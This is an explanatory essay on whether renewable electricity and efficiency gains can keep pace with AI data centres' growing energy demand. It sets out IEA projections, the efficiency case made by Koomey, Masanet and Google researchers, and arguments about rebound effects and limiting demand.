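# Whether renewable energy can sustain AI's growing demand: supply, efficiency and governance

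## How AI uses electricity, and what makes an energy source renewable

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers, most of them in data centres, which are buildings that house servers and their cooling and power equipment. Data centres used a little under 2% of the world's electricity in 2025. Their electricity use is growing several times faster than total electricity use, mainly because of AI, even though each AI task needs less energy than it did a year earlier. Meanwhile, governments and companies have been building wind and solar plants to replace coal and gas. Whether renewable power can meet AI's growing demand depends on how much electricity AI will need and how much clean power can reach data centres when they need it.

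### Training, inference and the chips that do them

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called parameters. During training, thousands of chips process huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the parameters a little at a time until the model does its job well, which can take weeks or months. Inference is the running of the finished model for users, whether to answer a one-line question or generate a video. A company trains a model roughly once, but runs inference for every request as long as the model stays in service. By April 2026, AI's energy use had already shifted decisively towards inference, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

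Training and running an AI model both consist mainly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another's results. An ordinary processor (a CPU) handles a few at a time. An accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), handles thousands at once and so needs far less electricity for each. But a server full of accelerators does so many calculations that its total power draw is very high. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

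Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a data centre also needs electricity to run fans, pumps and chillers. Engineers measure the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The IEA puts the world average in 2025 at 1.38, so for every 100 units of electricity the computers used, data centres used another 38 for cooling, power conversion and lighting.

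### Watts and watt-hours

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity. A watt-hour (Wh) is a unit of energy, the amount of electricity the machine uses over time. A 10-watt lamp uses 10 Wh in an hour and 240 Wh in a day. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 Wh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit for the yearly use of countries and industries, is a billion kWh.

News reports usually give the size of data centres in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), which can be converted to yearly consumption. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running without pause uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Data centres run well below their full rating. The IEA puts the world's installed capacity at 114 GW in 2025 and the average load at 48% of that, which gives 114 × 8.76 × 0.48, or about 480 TWh. The IEA's own total is 485 TWh, and the difference is due to rounding.

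A grid's ability to serve a site at six on a winter evening depends on power, while the year's fuel bill and emissions depend on energy. An operator can therefore buy plenty of clean energy over a year and still depend on a gas plant in a windless hour.

### Stocks and flows

Renewable energy comes from flows such as sunlight, wind, running water and the heat of the earth, which continue whether or not anyone uses them. A solar panel that generates electricity today does not reduce the sunlight available tomorrow. Coal, by contrast, is a stock, a fixed amount in the ground that took hundreds of millions of years to form and shrinks as power stations burn it. However, a power station can store coal and burn it on any night of the year. The IEA also counts modern bioenergy and renewable waste as renewable, but the argument over data centres is mostly about wind and sun. Nuclear power is carbon-free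 but not renewable, because uranium is also a stock.

A renewable flow such as sunlight never runs out, but only a limited amount arrives each hour. Full sun delivers about 1,000 watts to a square metre, and a good panel turns roughly a fifth of that, or 200 watts, into electricity. Night, cloud and low winter sun reduce the yearly average to perhaps 40 watts in a sunny place, or about 350 kWh a year from each square metre. Matching the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025 would take some 1,400 square kilometres of panels, a little less than the area of Greater London, not counting the gaps between rows.

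That is a lot of land, but not an impossible amount for the whole planet. The harder problems are that the panels would produce nothing at night, when the servers are still running, and that someone must build the panels, transformers and power lines. Engineers call wind and solar variable sources because their output depends on the weather. Firm power is electricity that a supplier can deliver whenever a customer needs it. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year through 2030, but data centres will have to share that growth with all other electricity users.

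### Tasks times energy per task

Nearly every argument about AI's electricity use can be placed in one line:

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

In an IEA example, people ask AI systems 10 billion questions a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, and each question uses 1 Wh, several times what companies disclose for a plain text question. The total would be 10 million kWh a day, or a little over 3.6 TWh a year, which is less than 1% of the electricity data centres use.

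An agentic task is a job in which a model plans and makes many calls to itself and to other software before it finishes. The IEA's indicative figure for such a job with a reasoning model is 50 Wh. If one question in ten became an agentic task, the average would rise to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 Wh, and the yearly total to about 21.5 TWh, with no change in the number of requests. From a simpler calculation of its own, the IEA infers that most of the capacity now on order must be for something other than text questions: training, video, agents, or business uses that do not show up in public figures. The companies that disclose energy per question have not published a breakdown by type of use.

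The identity also applies to growth. If energy per task halves while use triples, total electricity use rises by half. The IEA reports that energy per task has lately fallen at least tenfold a year, and that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the number of like-for-like tasks grew about fifteenfold. Major model providers reported three times as many active users, so the remaining factor of five would have to come from people doing more with AI and from tasks that use more energy. This inference is rough because AI-focused data centres also train models, and the tenfold fall applies to particular tasks rather than the whole changing mix.

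Training does not fit neatly into the identity. Analysts can spread its energy over all the tasks the model later performs or count it separately, and the two methods give quite different figures for energy per task.

The identity is a poor forecasting tool. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, criticises estimates that multiply the energy used per query by the growth in users. Both factors change, and they are linked, since cheaper inference tends to bring more use. Typical use has also shifted quickly from chat to reasoning models, which generate far more text per answer, and then to agents, which also load the ordinary CPUs, memory and storage around the accelerators. A forecast for 2030 has to start from something easier to count.

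### How the IEA arrives at its totals

The IEA counts servers. Its method, which it took over from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the number that manufacturers ship each year and the number they expect to ship over the next several. From shipments and typical lifetimes it works out how many machines are in place. For each kind of server it then estimates the average power draw:

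average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Utilisation is the share of the server's capacity that is actually at work. Take an invented server that draws 10 kW flat out and 2 kW when idle, and suppose that it is busy 60% of the time. Its average is (10 − 2) × 0.6 + 2 = 6.8 kW, or about 60,000 kWh over a year. The IEA adds storage drives and network equipment inside the building, multiplies by the PUE for that type of data centre and region, and sums the results. For 2025 the last step looks like this:

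| Type of data centre | Computing equipment (TWh) | PUE | Total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale (very large sites of the big technology companies) | 177 | 1.13 | 200 |
| Colocation and service provider (space or computing for rent) | 114 | 1.49 | 170 |
| Enterprise (a firm's own server rooms) | 61 | 1.89 | 115 |
| All | 352 | 1.38 | 485 |

This approach has the strength of relying on recorded sales of servers. Announced projects are a much less reliable guide. In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting for a grid connection, mostly data centres, passed 230 GW in January 2026, while the state grid's record demand is 85 GW. The approach is weaker in its assumptions about how heavily servers are used. The IEA applies US utilisation estimates worldwide and relies on published estimates for the idle power of accelerated servers.

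The IEA's estimate of 183 TWh for American data centres in 2024 can be partly checked against a range of 177 to 192 TWh that Mytton cites from EPRI, a power-industry research institute that works from lists of construction projects instead of shipments. Because the methods differ, this agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two estimates made the same way. Their projections for the United States in 2030 agree less, with 426 TWh from the IEA and 383 to 793 TWh from EPRI.

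### The scale, now and in 2030

World data-centre electricity use rose by 17% in 2025 to 485 TWh, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's central projection, the Base Case, has data-centre use roughly doubling to about 950 TWh in 2030. That would be about 3% of all electricity use that year, which the agency forecasts at 33,600 TWh, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres are concentrated in certain regions, and in some of these they already account for 20 to 30% of demand.

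AI-focused data centres, meaning those with large numbers of accelerated servers, are projected to reach about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 level. Subtracting them from the total for all data centres shows that conventional data centres also grow, from roughly 330 TWh to 480 TWh, and account for about a third of the increase. Both critics and defenders of AI sometimes quote the total as though it were all AI.

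The Base Case is one of four.

| Case | What the IEA assumes | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply chains | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | Stronger AI adoption; shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections ease over time | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as in Base; smaller and leaner models, perhaps more computing on users' own devices | 868 | 1,013 |
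| Headwinds | Slower adoption, weaker investment, local opposition and power-supply problems | 833 | 942 |

The lowest projection for 2030 is about 70% above the 2025 level. The highest is only 7% above the Base Case, because factories cannot make memory chips, transformers and gas turbines much faster in the next few years. The range widens after 2030, and the IEA calls its 2035 numbers exploratory.

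The IEA's High Efficiency case saves 77 TWh in 2030, or 8%, compared with the Base Case. All of that saving comes from enterprise data centres, which use half as much electricity as in the Base Case, while hyperscale and colocation sites use slightly more. The saving is therefore largely the result of moving work out of old server rooms. Mytton points out that the big AI laboratories began in hyperscale sites, so they already have that gain.

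Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports a newer and slightly higher figure from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which projects that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade, double the present level. If electricity use doubles and emissions rise by 70%, emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about 15%. They would have to fall by 50% to keep total emissions level.

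### Three views

People who accept figures of this size still disagree about what follows from them. Some think supply and efficiency can keep pace with demand, because energy per task will keep falling and the world can build clean power fast enough to cover the rest. Others think demand itself must be limited, because efficiency gains lead to more use and clean power that goes to AI cannot replace coal and gas elsewhere. A third group accepts growth only if whoever adds a data centre to the grid also adds the wind, solar or other carbon-free generation to run it.

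## The case that clean supply and efficiency can keep pace

Optimists point to warnings since the 1990s that computers were about to overwhelm the power grid, which have so far proved wrong. They add that data centres still use little electricity compared with factories, buildings and vehicles, and that AI may save more energy elsewhere than it uses. Google researchers have made the strongest version of the efficiency argument, and Microsoft has co-published work on the savings. Much of the evidence comes from Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, two American energy analysts who have studied data centres for about twenty years, and from Hannah Ritchie, a researcher who writes about environmental data. All three now attach conditions to the optimistic view.

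### Eight flat years

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, tested a popular claim that data centres' electricity use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next. Koomey was one of the five authors. They found hardly any growth, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%. Over the same years the number of compute instances, a measure of computing output, reached 6.5 times its 2010 level, a rise of 550%. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, lists the trends behind the totals:

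| Quantity | 2018 compared with 2010 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5 times |
| Data traffic | 11 times |
| Storage capacity | 26 times |
| Physical servers | 1.3 times |
| Server electricity per unit of computing | a quarter |
| Storage-drive electricity per terabyte | about a tenth |
| PUE | 25% lower |
| Total electricity | 1.06 times |

A large part of the saving came from running applications on fewer, busier servers. Firms used to give each application its own server, which drew much of its full power while doing very little. Virtualisation software makes one physical server behave like several, so it can run many applications. Suppose a server draws 200 W when idle and 500 W at full load. Five of them, each 10% busy, draw 5 × 230 = 1,150 W. One server doing all that work at 50% utilisation draws 350 W, less than a third as much. Worldwide, 6.5 times the instances ran on only 1.3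 times the servers, so the average server carried five times as many.

When firms closed their own server rooms and rented computing from cloud companies, the work moved to very large sites that needed far less electricity for cooling. Many customers shared the servers there, so one could use capacity that another left idle. Newer servers and storage drives also did more work per kilowatt-hour.

Computing output grew by about 26% a year, and output per kilowatt-hour grew almost as fast, by about 25%. The study concluded that known efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of demand after 2018, provided that governments and industry kept pushing for efficiency. At 26% a year, demand doubles in about three years.

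In the United States, the flat stretch ended soon afterwards. *Data center energy and AI in 2025* (Mytton, 2025) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures of 76 TWh for American data centres in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. The laboratory's latest estimate, in its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), is that data centres could use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3%.

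Even the flat years are less certain than the 6% figure suggests. The Borderstep Institute in Germany, whose model Mytton also regards as credible, put world use at 350 to 500 TWh in 2021. Use is unlikely to have climbed that far from 205 TWh in three years, so the two groups probably disagree about the level, and perhaps about the trend.

### Whether AI can repeat it

Mytton argues that because the big AI laboratories began in hyperscale sites, the biggest efficiency lever of the 2010s "has already been pulled". The small savings left in cooling support his argument. A site with a PUE of 1.13, the hyperscale average, would save only 12% of its electricity if it eliminated all its overhead. There is probably less idle capacity to eliminate, too. The IEA notes that data-centre customers already have a strong incentive to keep chips busy, because the chips cost so much more than the electricity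 they use.

But most of the gain came from the machines and how firms used them, not from cooling. Electricity per compute instance fell about sixfold between 2010 and 2018, and better PUE accounts for a factor of only 1.3, which leaves a factor of about 4.6 for the machines and their use. AI has similar sources of improvement, and Mytton lists better accelerators, better model designs, higher utilisation, better scheduling, and smaller models taking over more of the work. Amazon told investors in early 2026 that its Trainium3 chip gives 30 to 40% more performance for the money than Trainium2, although performance per dollar is only a rough guide to performance per watt.

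Koomey and Masanet add in *Understanding AI Energy Use* (Veolia Institute and Microsoft, February 2026) that current technology is still far from the physical limits of computing. They also compare the AI boom with the early 2000s. Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, and the shock prompted a drive for efficiency that later flattened the curve. In the first years of the AI boom, companies likewise bought whatever chips they could get, then turned to efficiency when they ran into constraints. If the pattern holds, data centres' electricity use will flatten again after the current surge.

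Koomey and Masanet write that efficiency gains "may not outpace demand growth". They attribute the current rise in demand to the rapid spread of a new technology, and reject the idea, known as the Jevons paradox, that efficiency itself is driving it.

Efficiency is improving much faster now than in the 2010s, but demand is growing much faster too. The energy needed for a given AI task has lately fallen at least tenfold a year, whereas electricity per compute instance fell by about 20% a year in the 2010s. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. In the 2010s, modest efficiency gains were enough to flatten electricity use because demand grew by only 26% a year. That plateau is therefore good evidence that efficiency will keep improving, but much weaker evidence that the gains will be enough, which depends on how long AI use keeps multiplying.

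### False alarms, old and new

Koomey's second argument concerns the quality of forecasts. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, 2026), a talk to Ohio manufacturers in August, reviews earlier scares. In 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal, the PCs are coming". People claimed in that period that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that all computers used 13%, a share that would grow to 50% within ten or twenty years. The true shares were about 1% and 3%. A claim that a wireless PalmPilot (a hand-held organiser) used as much electricity as a refrigerator was too high by a factor of 2,000. One of the two writers of the *Forbes* article published *The Cloud Begins with Coal* in 2013, in the middle of the plateau.

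Koomey thinks today's forecasts share some of these faults. Utilities earn money by building plants and lines, so they have a reason to expect growth. Developers ask several utilities about the same project, and each utility may count it. Koomey quotes the head of Vistra, an American power company, who thinks the queues for grid connections may be three to five times too long. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, found that utilities may be overstating data-centre demand by as much as 40%, Canary Media reports. Total US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. The growth is local, and *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (Koomey, 2026) shows significant growth in only one of Ohio's four major utility areas.

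He places the usual forecasts at the high end of the plausible range. His reasons include that AI companies still charge much less than their services cost, that resistance from users and local politics is growing, and that smaller models may prove good enough. But he also told the manufacturers that no one can say how much electricity AI will need in a few years, and he wants planners to consider everything from rapid growth to decline.

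This is a strong argument against taking connection queues at face value, but a much weaker one against estimates that start from the servers manufacturers ship. Koomey and Masanet helped to write one of those estimates, the Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report, which projected that American data centres' electricity use would grow from 176 TWh in 2023 to between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. In *New report out today*, Koomey (2025) also expected new factories, electric vehicles and buildings to add much more to US demand than data centres. That now looks doubtful, because on the IEA's 2026 figures data centres could account for as much as half of US growth to 2030.

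Koomey's client list includes AMD, Intel and Microsoft, and Amazon paid for a recent study of his on data centres' water use. He published the spreadsheet behind the 2020 results, so readers can check them.

### Google's forecast for training

In April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, a group of mostly Google researchers made a stronger forecast than any in Koomey's work. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued that four practices could cut the energy of training by up to 100 times and its carbon dioxide emissions by up to 1,000 times. The practices were choosing efficient model designs, using chips built for machine learning, training in efficient cloud data centres, and placing the work where the grid is clean. The cut in emissions is larger because location affects only emissions.

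The evidence came from Google's own record, in which machine learning of all kinds, including everyday use, had stayed below 15% of the company's energy use for three years. But Google's total energy use was growing, so even a steady share meant that machine learning was using more energy. The forecast that training emissions would fall also depended on the whole field adopting the four practices.

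Large AI developers did take up much of this advice, training on specialised chips in hyperscale sites. But Koomey and Masanet say that AI researchers "often plowed efficiency gains back into training even bigger models", including in the latest boom. According to the IEA, the combined electricity use of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta grew by 20% in 2024, to 110 TWh. Grok 4 alone reportedly took 0.31 TWh to train (cited in Ritchie, 2026, *How much electricity does AI consume?*), equivalent to 35 megawatts running continuously for a year. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which cites Patterson's paper, concludes that these impacts are still growing.

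Companies do not publish how they divide their electricity between training and running models, so outsiders cannot directly check Patterson and colleagues' forecast of training emissions, but the available evidence suggests that these emissions are rising. The forecast's weakness was that good practice lowers the energy of a given training run, while total emissions also depend on the number and size of runs. Competition between laboratories increased both. Inference has also overtaken training, so total demand could keep growing even if training reached a plateau.

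### A small share of a large total

Ritchie argues that AI's share of energy use is small. She estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and less than 0.2% of all the energy people use, including fuel for cars, boilers and furnaces. "The AI debate is an electricity one, not an energy one," she writes. The IEA expects data centres to account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, with the rest coming from vehicles, air conditioning, industry and rising incomes. It also projects that data centres' emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of the electricity sector's total.

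Supporters argue that if the world can build clean power for its other needs, it can build a little more for data centres. Data-centre demand will grow by about 93 TWh a year to 2030, while renewable output should grow by about 1,000 TWh a year, and solar and wind could supply far more than that. Data-centre companies have also signed contracts for renewable power equal to almost half of the sector's current consumption.

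One person's AI use can take very little electricity. A hundred text questions take about 30 Wh, which the average American uses in little more than a minute. Ritchie does not extend this conclusion to agents. Someone who ran 24 demanding agentic tasks a day would use about 2.4 kWh, or 7% of an average American's daily electricity use.

Demand from data centres is also concentrated in a few places. They use about 1.5% of electricity worldwide, but about 5% in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. The world average is therefore of little use to a grid operator in Ireland. Ritchie compares the situation to powering all the world's kettles or washing machines from a handful of grids, and she calls this concentration the key challenge.

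Even a small share can grow. In the IEA's Base Case, data centres use about two and a half times as much electricity in 2035 as in 2025, while their emissions double, so emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by only about a fifth. These projections support the optimists if "keeping pace" means supplying data centres without overwhelming the world's power system, but not if it means stopping AI's emissions from growing.

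### What AI could save

The optimists' remaining argument is that AI can offset its energy use by cutting waste elsewhere. The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035 if whole sectors adopted them, with about 8 EJ of that coming from industry. The total is about 3,750 TWh, or 3% of global final energy consumption. Data centres would use about 1,200 TWh in 2035 in the IEA's Base Case, so roughly a third of the potential savings would match their consumption, unit for unit. The real break-even point is higher, because much of the saving would be fuel, and a gas plant burns about two units of fuel for each unit of electricity.

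Some of these applications already work. One system adjusts heating and cooling on more than 1.5 million devices in eight European countries, giving grid operators 2 GW of demand they can turn down when supply is short. In Chile, a forecasting model that is up to 15% more accurate than the previous standard lets the grid take in more wind power.

The IEA says, however, that the savings will come only if barriers to wider use fall. In its survey of energy companies, the most common barrier was a lack of digital skills. Utilities also hold data in separate, incompatible systems, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity use. Much of the equipment is not connected, and only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters. Many regulated utilities earn a return on what they spend on physical assets, so they may prefer a new power line to software that would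 do the same job more cheaply.

Uptake of AI in the energy sector has been slow. The IEA describes most successes so far as individual case studies, and expects the sector's use of AI to stay confined to small pilots unless policy changes. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this with the surge in electricity use at AI-focused data centres. Most of the savings are still projections.

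It is also doubtful how much of the saving comes from the kind of AI that drives data-centre growth. The models that tune a blast furnace or a building's heating are usually small and specialised, and the IEA puts their energy footprint many orders of magnitude below that of the frontier models behind that growth. The economist Philippe Aghion makes a similar distinction in the Veolia Institute's *AI and Climate Change* (2026), part of a joint publication with Microsoft. He argues that the debate has "largely overlooked" AI's potential to save resources, but the savings he describes come from traditional AI models, which need much less energy. A factory could get most of these benefits without another gigawatt-scale data centre. However, techniques from the large models have improved the small ones, so the two kinds of AI are not entirely separate.

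Savings can also shrink once people respond to them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, estimate what would happen in the United States if AI spread fully through commercial buildings, industry and transport. Leaving aside energy for entirely new services, their calculation is:

net change = energy affected × [(1 − saving) × (1 + extra activity) − 1]

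If AI cuts the energy per delivery by 10% but cheaper deliveries raise their number by 20%, energy use rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). He and colleagues find that commercial buildings would save about 64 TWh a year, because offices need only so much heating and light, while industry would use about 370 TWh more and transport about 330 TWh more. The net increase would be about 630 TWh, with a range from 150 to 1,200 TWh. The central figure is more than three times what American data centres used in 2023.

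These results depend on assumptions about extra activity. He and colleagues took them from studies of other technologies, because nobody has yet measured the effect for AI in these sectors. But the IEA's 13.5 EJ is not a firm forecast either, because it describes what wide adoption could achieve. In February 2026, Masanet told a US congressional committee that the evidence does not adequately support many corporate claims about AI's environmental benefits (Bren School, 2026). He and Koomey think it is impossible to know in advance whether AI will raise or lower society's energy use in the long run, and want researchers to measure energy use before and after organisations deploy AI systems.

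## The case that AI's energy use must be limited

Optimists judge clean supply and efficiency by whether the power system can cope with AI. People who want to limit AI's energy use set a harder test, which is that the total environmental burden has to fall. Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, distinguish relative reductions (less energy, carbon or water per query) from absolute reductions (lower totals). They accept that efficiency gains are real, but object when companies and researchers treat gains per query as evidence that growth is sustainable. Google, for instance, reported more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, yet its data centres' electricity use rose by 27% in 2024.

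### The argument in steps

The case for a limit is spread over several works, each of which makes part of it. Put together, it runs like this:

1. At any given hour and place, only a limited amount of clean power is available.
2. AI competes for that power with heating, transport and the replacement of coal and gas.
3. AI's demand for computing has no natural saturation point, meaning a level at which users have enough.
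4. Companies reinvest efficiency gains in more computing, so the gains do not lower the total.
5. Cutting emissions and meeting basic needs should come before further growth in AI.

Therefore governments must limit AI's total energy use, because neither satisfied users nor better technology will do it for them.

The claims about supply, competition, saturation and reinvestment are empirical, but the claim about priorities is a value judgement. Someone could accept every empirical claim and still think that AI's benefits justify the power it uses. The conclusion also depends on a less obvious value judgement, that public authorities rather than prices should determine who goes without when clean power is short.

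### Competition for clean power

The Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, a joint statement from February 2025 signed by more than 100 civil-society groups, argues that if new data centres take renewable power that other sectors need, they shift emissions to those sectors instead of replacing fossil fuels.

A hypothetical grid supplies 100 TWh of electricity a year, 60 from clean sources and 40 from coal. If new wind farms add 10 TWh and demand stays the same, coal falls to 30 TWh. If new data centres use the extra 10 TWh, coal stays at 40. The data centres may hold contracts for all the new wind power and report no emissions from their electricity, but the grid generates 10 TWh more from coal than it would without them, which releases roughly 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Heat pumps and electric cars would also use the wind power, but they replace gas boilers and petrol engines.

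The example assumes that builders add 10 TWh whatever happens. If the data centres' owners paid for wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built, the competition would largely disappear, although developers would still draw on the same supply of transformers, sites and grid connections. Worldwide, data centres' extra demand to 2030 equals less than a tenth of the growth in renewable output, but the competition is much more serious on grids such as Ireland's, where data centres are concentrated.

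In an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group, the writer Naomi Klein argues that the race to build ever larger models is incompatible with climate goals. She also argues that the electricity this requires has helped the fossil fuel industry survive just as renewable markets begin to emerge.

### Why earlier services levelled off

The claim that AI has no saturation point comes mainly from *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that human attention and data used to limit the demand for computing, but that neither limits the newest kinds of AI.

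People's attention limits demand for services such as video streaming. Nobody can watch for more than 24 hours a day, and a phone screen can show only so much detail. Once most people watch as much as they want at a quality their screens can display, more efficient servers reduce electricity use, because viewers have little reason to stream more video.

The data limit applied to training. Early language models learned from human writing, and once a model had trained on most of the good text on the internet, making it bigger improved it less and less. Developers turned to more efficient designs and to methods that remove unnecessary calculations from a finished model. Because larger models offered little gain, developers could use less computation overall instead of putting what they saved into a bigger model.

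Reasoning models loosen the data limit because they improve with more computing alone. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and longer chains tend to give better answers. More elaborate methods have the model explore several lines of thought, drop the weak ones and combine the rest. In training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems well. The model's attempts serve as its practice material, and a second model can grade them. The reward is easy to define in mathematics, where a proof is either correct or not. Developers who want a better model can therefore nearly always make good use of more chips.

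Agents loosen the limit that human attention puts on AI use, because software sends the requests and no person has to read most of the output. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) envisages billions or even trillions of agents, along with countless robots. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) offers a thought experiment in which everyday apps on 1.47 billion phones use AI and together send up to 88 billion requests a second, or about 60 from each phone. Even if each request used only a thousandth of a watt-hour, answering them all would need about 317 GW, nearly three times the capacity of all the world's data centres in 2025. Software can generate almost any number of requests, but nobody could supply that much computing today, and few of those requests would be worth paying for.

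The historical part of the saturation argument is weaker than the part about reasoning models. Wiesner and colleagues attribute the flat electricity use of the 2010s to both efficiency and saturation. Particular services may have matured, but total demand for computing showed no sign of levelling off, and electricity use stayed flat because efficiency kept up. Reasoning AI may therefore be less of a break with the past than they suggest. This gives optimists little support, since it means that flat electricity use depended on efficiency all along. Wiesner and colleagues think hardware is now approaching its physical limits, which Koomey and Masanet dispute.

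### Money, chips and the value of a better answer

Even if more computing keeps improving models, people may not want to pay for all of it. Wiesner and colleagues themselves write that the gains require exponential investment, so each improvement costs much more than the last.

Suppose a wrong answer costs a business $10, and every tenfold increase in computing halves the chance of an error. One cent of computing gives a 10% error rate, ten cents gives 5% and a dollar gives 2.5%. Spending ten cents instead of one avoids 50 cents of expected losses, so it is worth doing. Spending a dollar would cost another 90 cents and avoid only 25 cents more, so the business stops at ten cents. Now suppose chips become ten times as efficient and computing costs a tenth as much. A 2.5% error rate costs only ten cents, so the business pays for it. Halving the error rate again would cost another 90 cents and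 avoid about 12 cents of losses, so the business stops there.

The business spent as much money and used as much electricity as before, but got a better answer. It reinvested the whole efficiency gain, as Wiesner and colleagues predict, yet its electricity use did not grow. Total use would rise only with more users, more tasks, or tasks valuable enough to justify longer reasoning. All of these are plausible, and the 50% rise in electricity use at AI-focused data centres in 2025 suggests some are already happening.

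Customers may also fail to pay for everything companies plan to build. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), announced plans would raise installed capacity about 2.6-fold by 2029, while the data that chips must move to produce each token (a word or part of a word) falls by about 30% a year. To keep the new capacity busy, the number of tokens would have to grow more than sevenfold over three years, almost doubling every year. Agents' use of tokens is now growing faster than that, but this growth may not last, whereas efficiency gains are permanent. According to the same analysis, governments and companies that use AI agents to run simulations and experiments would be less sensitive to price. They have long-term budgets for the work and may keep buying when other customers cut back.

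*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) partly supports both sides. In its model, changing how strongly users respond to price moved electricity demand by no more than 5% in either direction. The assumed response to income mattered far more. If demand for AI computing rises by 3.5% for every 1% rise in income, mid-century electricity use can be about 150% higher than in the baseline. These responses are assumptions that nobody has measured for AI over such a long period. If the results are roughly right, demand will keep growing as people get richer, which supports the claim about saturation. But cheaper computing would be a minor cause of that growth, which would greatly weaken the worry that efficiency feeds demand.

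Shortages of chips and power equipment are a firmer limit for the next few years. Wiesner and colleagues cite announcements as evidence of a new phase of expansion, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company wanted to be able to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At the present average load, a year of production at that rate would add about 220 TWh to annual electricity use, more than twice the yearly growth that the IEA expects from all data centres. Such announcements are poor evidence of what companies will build. However, supply shortages postpone demand rather than remove it, and the gap between the IEA's Lift-Off and Base Cases widens from 7% in 2030 to 37% in 2035.

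The case for limiting AI's energy use needs only the claim that demand will outgrow the clean power available to it over the next decade or two, and the replies about money and chips do not rule that out. It does not depend on the stronger claim by Wiesner and colleagues that demand is "virtually unbounded", which nobody has shown.

### Where the savings go

Wright, Igel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficiency Is Not Enough* how energy savings can be lost within a single research project. Someone who makes a model efficient enough to train on one GPU may then train it for longer, add more data and test more settings. In an invented example, five training runs at 10 kWh each use 50 kWh, while forty runs of a more efficient model at 2 kWh each use 80 kWh.

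Wright and colleagues give two other reasons why efficiency falls short. First, fewer calculations do not always mean less energy, and using less energy does not always lower emissions, because electricity is much dirtier at some times and places than at others. Second, efficient operation does not reduce embodied emissions, the greenhouse gases released in making chips, servers and buildings. They report estimates that these account for about 10% of total emissions for data centres and 40 to 80% for devices such as phones and sensors. Embodied emissions can also grow if cheaper hardware leads people to buy more of it. They still want work on efficiency to continue, and ask researchers to say exactly what has become more efficient.

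In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker blame the structure of the industry for AI's rising energy use. They write that efficiency gains are "systematically reinvested" to expand markets. At Meta, for example, they report that electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains because the gains encouraged new uses. A few firms dominate, rules are weak, investors want quick returns and companies keep their data secret, and these conditions reinforce one another. Schön and colleagues therefore doubt that voluntary pledges or better algorithms would be enough on their own. Their method is better suited to describing risks than measuring them, since one person selected the literature and they present their six interviews only as illustrations.

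In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) reject the question of whether AI is good or bad for the climate overall, because the answer depends on business incentives, laws and people's habits as well as the technology. They agree with Koomey and Masanet that earlier alarms about computing proved false and that researchers need better data, but they see no reason why AI must follow the same path as computing did. They also warn that applying the Jevons paradox to AI oversimplifies how a technology spreads.

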